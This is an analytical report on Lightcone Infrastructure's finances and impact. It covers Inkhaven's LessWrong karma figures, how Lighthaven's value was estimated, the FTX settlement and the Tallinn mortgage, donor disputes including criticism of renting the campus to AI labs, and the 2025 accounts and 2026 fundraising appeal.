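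### Inkhaven's popular posts

Inkhaven, the daily blogging residency, has the clearest numbers on what people produced at Lighthaven. LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, which gives each post a score called karma. Lightcone Infrastructure compared the posts that Inkhaven's writers put on the site in November 2025 with everyone else's. The last row of the table is calculated from Lightcone's figures.

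| LessWrong posts, November 2025 | Inkhaven writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts in the month's top 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Share of posts that reached the top 20 | 5.2% | 1.7% |

A post by an Inkhaven writer was therefore about three times as likely to reach the top 20 as a post by anyone else. Lightcone estimated that it was about twice as likely, but compared Inkhaven's posts with the average for all posts, including Inkhaven's.

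The residency clearly got people to publish, and readers liked the results. One reader thought the range of topics was much more interesting than in September. It is much less clear that being at Lighthaven improved the writing, because the 41 participants may have been getting more karma than the average LessWrong author before they arrived. They cared enough about blogging to pay for a month of it, and Lightcone described them as great writers.

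The writers could also choose which posts to put on LessWrong. If all 41 published every day, they wrote about 1,230 posts that month, and only about one in six appeared on LessWrong. They may well have kept the weaker ones for their own blogs. They were also living with dozens of other people who were interested in their work and could vote for it.

A fairer test would compare each writer's karma before, during and after the residency, or compare the residents with similar people who wrote every day at home. Halfhaven, an online writing challenge held that autumn, might offer a rough version of the second comparison. Without that kind of comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the campus from that of a daily deadline. Good alignment research also needs mostly different qualities from a popular blog post, and it may take months and interest only a few specialists.

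### What organisers would pay

Lightcone has also tried to put a dollar value on Lighthaven, using a method it developed for negotiating prices with organisations it already knew. An event's organiser states the most it would pay before preferring its next-best option. Lightcone estimates the additional cost of hosting the event and charges a price halfway between the two figures.

In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 negotiations, organisers valued their events, on average, at about twice what they cost to host. If an event costs $100 to host, the organiser would pay up to $200, and the price is $150, then the event is worth 1.33 times what Lightcone earns from it. Lightcone applied this 1.33 ratio to its projected 2025 event revenue of $3.1 million, which gives a total value of about $4.1 million. The campus cost $3.6 million to run that year, including mortgage interest, so Lighthaven appears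 to have created about $500,000 more value than that.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly right. If organisers valued events at only 1.4 times their cost, the price in the example would be $120 and the value would be 1.17 times revenue. The total would then be about $3.6 million, just enough to cover the costs.

Lightcone had to assume that the organisations in those negotiations were typical of all its customers. A couple who book a wedding at the full commercial rate may value the venue quite differently, and a donor to AI safety is not paying for their enjoyment. The organisers also had a reason to give low figures, because a higher valuation meant a higher bill. That would make the estimate too low, and Lightcone says many of them raised their valuations after the event.

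The larger difficulty is that the organisers were mostly comparing one venue with another. An organiser could reasonably pay more for Lighthaven because it has bedrooms or because its staff are easy to work with. That doesn't show whether the event should take place in person or whether attending will improve anyone's research. Many organisers are also charities, so their answers reflect how much money donors have given them. Lightcone accepts this limit and presents the estimate as a reason to fund Lighthaven only for people who already think the organisations that meet there are worth funding.

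### When will anyone know?

The research fellowship MATS seems the best place to look for an effect on alignment, since its fellows did research while at Lighthaven. But even impressive later jobs and papers wouldn't show what the building contributed, because MATS also selects promising applicants and gives them mentors and colleagues. Isolating the effect of meeting in person would require comparing them with similar fellows who had the same kind of mentoring remotely. MATS's move to its own premises in 2026 suggests that it still wants its fellows in one place.

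In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka set a demanding standard for judging the campus. He wrote that a substantial part of its impact should appear as better research and writing on LessWrong and elsewhere, and that something would have gone quite wrong if he saw no such effect. He was optimistic about the early signs but thought it would take another two to three years to know, which means between late 2026 and late 2027.

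A year later, Habryka still found Lighthaven's wider benefits "really hard to estimate". He guessed that about ten of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year had happened there during events. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years, but this can't be attributed to the campus, because Lightcone had also helped to launch *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. Habryka saw little new evidence that year about whether LessWrong was producing more intellectual progress.

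## Why did Lightcone run short of money in 2024, and what did donors dispute?

In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next twelve months. Two of its three main funders had stopped giving, and the third was giving less. In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka asked the public for the whole $3 million, and readers questioned him in the comments about salaries, prices and the campus itself.

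### How the money ran out

The three funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides most of SFF's money. The Future Fund, FTX's grant programme, ended when FTX collapsed. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Habryka never planned for the campus to pay for itself and expected donors to cover a gap of about $1 million a year.

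FTX's bankruptcy estate then sued Lightcone. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received from FTX, and spent roughly another 15% on legal fees, which implies original funding of around $3.4 million and a legal bill of around $500,000. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy in 2023. The estate separately recovered the disputed $1 million hotel deposit from the title company, the firm handling the sale. Habryka said Lightcone had no control over that money.

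Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on future donations. When SFF's evaluators recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn now expects to pay only half of it, until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. SFF would have to recommend about $2.6 million in grants before Lightcone received them in full again. SFF money was already hard for Lightcone to get. SFF has strict conflict-of-interest rules, and many of its evaluators are friends with Lightcone's staff, so about half of the evaluators usually have to recuse themselves.

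Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone for a different reason. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, and it would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. He also said Good Ventures had ruled out funding almost any work to build the rationalist community, even as a small part of an organisation's activities. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, confirmed that Good Ventures had left this area but did not say why.

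Lightcone had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. It got through 2023 partly on gifts from individuals, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb.

### The mortgage

Tallinn is also Lighthaven's mortgage lender. In late 2024 the loan stood at about $20 million, including $3.5 million for the renovation. Lightcone pays about 5% interest, or $1 million, once a year. It could not easily make the payment due in November 2024 and negotiated a delay until March 2025. The next payment was due in November 2025, so two fell within the twelve months covered by the appeal. Two-thirds of the $3 million would go to Tallinn as interest, although he remained one of Lightcone's most important donors.

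Selling the campus would not necessarily clear the debt. Habryka valued it at $20 million as a conference venue, but thought a buyer who turned it back into an ordinary hotel might pay only about $15 million. One donor asked whether Lightcone would have bought the campus without the prospect of FTX money. Habryka replied that the purchase made sense in hindsight, but nobody would have taken the risk of funding it beforehand. He estimated the campus had cost about $2.5 million more than keeping the old Lightcone Offices open would have.

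The appeal raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's next appeal, in December 2025, grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist grant programme, helped cover the delayed payment in mid-2025. Lightcone had been preparing to borrow at a poor interest rate against a building it owned next door, but no longer needed to.

### Did past funders still think highly of Lightcone?

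Habryka told donors that they had an unusual opportunity, because Lightcone's funders had left for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work. As far as he knew, none of them thought Lightcone was less cost-effective than before, and he believed several had come to value it more.

The evidence from Open Philanthropy supports this for LessWrong but not for Lighthaven. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Funders typically use exit grants to give an organisation time to find money elsewhere. Lightcone's largest project outside LessWrong that year was renovating Lighthaven, though Open Philanthropy did not name it. The exit grant gives little reason to think that Open Philanthropy's staff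 were enthusiastic about the campus, though it doesn't prove that they thought badly of it.

Rose took a similar view in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in 2025, calling LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum strongly positive and saying that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best options. But Rose had no strong view on Lighthaven and didn't know whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone if Good Ventures had allowed it. Rose also suspected that extra money would achieve less at LessWrong than at many other organisations, because users write most of the site's content.

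SFF's evaluators kept recommending grants to Lightcone, which is better evidence for the organisation as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI safety charities, made Lightcone his top choice and called Lighthaven by far the best event venue he had seen. He disclosed that he knew everyone involved and sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation.

### What donors objected to

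Some donors wanted to support only part of Lightcone, but they disagreed about which part. One had given $500 because of LessWrong and was unhappy that so much of the money seemed to be going to Lighthaven. Another would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone, but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew readers and writers away from independent blogs. Both wanted Lightcone to separate LessWrong from Lighthaven.

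Habryka didn't think donors could fund LessWrong without also funding the campus. The same small team works on everything, and a gift reserved for LessWrong would free other money for the campus unless such gifts exceeded what Lightcone already planned to spend on the site. He later compared it to investing in Google DeepMind, which people can only do by buying shares in Google. He is right about how the budget works, but this doesn't help a donor who wants to support the forum and not the campus.

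The $500 donor also feared that Lighthaven's costs would eventually bring down LessWrong. Habryka thought LessWrong was more likely to endanger Lighthaven. Apart from the delayed interest, he expected the campus to come within about $100,000 of breaking even, so most of the donations would go to LessWrong and other unpaid work. The donor was convinced and gave another $500.

But the original worry was a good one. A member of Lightcone's team acknowledged in the same discussion that Lighthaven made the organisation riskier, because many of the venue's costs are hard to avoid and a bad year for bookings would threaten everything else Lightcone does. Habryka said that missing the mortgage payments would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. In a bad year, Lightcone could postpone new website features, but it would still owe the same interest on its $20 million loan.

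Another reader, writing under a pseudonym, asked why six core staff would cost $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and suggested cutting salaries in half. Habryka answered that Lightcone had already done that for six to eight months. He was taking no salary and had donated about $300,000. He added that the $230,000 included food, office space, insurance and payroll taxes, and actual salaries were about 20% lower. Lightcone's normal policy was to pay about 70% of what someone could earn in industry. He expected to lose staff if the cuts continued, and the budget seems to have assumed a return to normal pay.

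The same reader suggested charging regular customers almost as much as they were willing to pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone failed. Habryka agreed that splitting the benefit equally with customers had been generous. Lightcone had begun to bargain harder and planned to raise prices, because more people wanted dates than it could accommodate. But he wasn't sure harder bargaining had brought in more money, since customers resist prices they consider unfair.

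A commenter on the 2025 appeal also claimed that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. The servers cost only about $120,000 a year, but in 2024 Habryka estimated that the roughly four people working on the site cost about $800,000. He argued that the old LessWrong had decayed because nobody was developing it, even though its servers were running and it still had moderators, and that the new one would die within three or four years if Lightcone slowed down a lot. The earlier decline makes this plausible, though it doesn't show that the site needs four people rather than two.

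The objection that Lighthaven mainly benefits people who live nearby is harder to answer. The $500 donor guessed that people in Berkeley overvalued the campus and everyone else undervalued it. In 2025, an AI safety researcher wrote that they had met a co-author at Lighthaven, and that a colleague there had persuaded them to change the direction of their project. The resulting paper had helped the researcher's career a lot. However, the researcher thought the paper might have been possible at another Berkeley office, and had been to so many parties at Lighthaven that giving money felt more like paying for entertainment. Habryka advised the researcher to give a symbolic amount and build up savings.

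A donor who gave $100,000 in 2024 gave nothing the following year. The donor still admired LessWrong but thought that Lightcone mostly made other people more effective, and there weren't many people the donor wanted to make more effective. Ideally, the donor wanted someone else to take over Lighthaven, one or two people to maintain LessWrong, and the rest of the team to do their own research. A staff member replied that Lightcone regularly considered cutting LessWrong back to basic maintenance and kept deciding against it. Improving Lightcone's finances would not address the donor's objection, which was close to Habryka's own doubts when he closed the Lightcone Offices.

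### Whom should Lighthaven host?

In June 2024 the Guardian reported on FTX's money and on Manifest, the forecasting conference at Lighthaven. Manifest's guests had included Richard Hanania, a right-wing commentator who has disowned racist articles he once wrote under a pseudonym. The following year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to the campus for a conference on progress studies. People who believe OpenAI endangers everyone's lives found his visit at least as troubling as Hanania's.

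Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong writer, argued that people who wanted to improve the world should not donate to Lightcone. Samin's main complaint was that donors might be subsidising a venue that Lightcone would rent to the companies racing to build dangerous AI. Samin cited a 2024 comment in which Habryka said he would rent to teams from those companies for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". Samin also criticised how Habryka handled personal conflicts, and thought most of the credit for LessWrong belonged to its writers. Lightcone included a summary of Samin's case in its 2025 appeal, alongside the endorsements.

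Habryka objected that Samin kept misrepresenting him. Lightcone looks for customers whose work it values, and it charges more, sometimes far more, for events it considers harmful. Google DeepMind's alignment team would probably get a large discount, Anthropic's would pay a small surcharge, and an OpenAI team working on capabilities would pay much more. He said this had always been his policy. He would exclude people who were violent or disruptive, but not people he merely disagreed with, because that would pressure everyone around him to conform. He thought Altman had given plenty of grounds for exclusion, but not enough to justify cutting off every organisation that invited him.

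Samin replied that "somewhat more" and a potentially enormous premium were different policies, and that donors should know which one applied. Samin didn't make this objection to Manifest. Hosting a conference that invited Hanania was consistent with how Lightcone described itself to donors, whatever one thought of him.

Habryka has the stronger argument about guests, because a venue for debates about AI would be much less useful if AI developers could never come. But Samin was right to ask for a clearer policy on prices, and Habryka conceded that his earlier writing could reasonably have led someone to expect only a modest surcharge. A surcharge also goes to Lightcone, not to the people an event might harm, so donors have to trust Habryka to set it high enough and spend the money well.

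### The 2025 accounts

Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost about $3.6 million, including that year's interest, leaving a shortfall of $0.4 million. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects spent $1.7 million more than they brought in. With the $1 million of interest postponed from 2024, the total shortfall was $3.1 million, almost exactly what donors gave in 2025. About 45% of those donations went to the campus.

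Lightcone's figures for two years, in millions of dollars, compare the campus's performance with its forecasts. They count each interest payment in the year it was originally due, despite the delay in paying.

| Lighthaven | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mortgage interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
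| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Habryka underestimated demand in both years, and he underestimated costs by even more in 2025. He had expected running costs to stay flat as bookings grew, but they rose by about 60%, although Lightcone may have divided its costs between the campus and its other work differently each year. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and if it succeeds, it will get that money back and the campus will have come close to breaking even.

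Of the two events Lightcone organised itself, LessOnline made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 and Inkhaven lost about $50,000, mainly because Lightcone could have rented the campus to someone else that month. Inkhaven's writers paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, and about half of them needed financial help.

### The appeal for 2026

In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money left. It needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. Habryka wrote that with less than $1.4 million he expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven. If it raised only $1.4 million, Lightcone would mortgage the building next door, which would cost it $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's existing posts, but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. The $500 donor had feared that the website's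 future would come to depend on the campus, and Lightcone was now asking donors to fund the two together.

Losing MATS added to the pressure. The fellowship had brought in about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. But it had paid less per day than almost any other customer, so Habryka thought the campus would eventually earn more without it. He forecast that revenue would rise by $100,000 to $200,000 even in 2026, which would require $1.3 million to $1.4 million of other business. Habryka was so keen to fill the empty dates that he considered a $100,000 booking as good as a $70,000 donation.

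Scott Alexander, who had given Lightcone $100,000 in 2023, advertised the new appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. That was only about $57,000 above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. The real total was probably higher, since Lightcone also accepted cryptocurrency and other large gifts directly.

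The campus was still in use that autumn. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) mocks an event held there in September, describing it as full of people with soft hands and craft drinks.

Habryka had also hoped that new donors would appear. In December 2025 he estimated about a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026, and expected its employees to give away billions of dollars a year if it did.

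Habryka doesn't want Lightcone to get more than about 40% of its money from the companies building advanced AI or their current employees, except DeepMind's safety staff. He fears that such donors would share many opinions and might all stop giving if Lightcone criticised their employers, and he already regrets relying so much on Open Philanthropy. On a budget of $2 million, Lightcone would have to raise at least $1.2 million a year from other people. He expects this to become easier, because AI company employees may take over funding other charities, leaving those charities' current donors with more to give.
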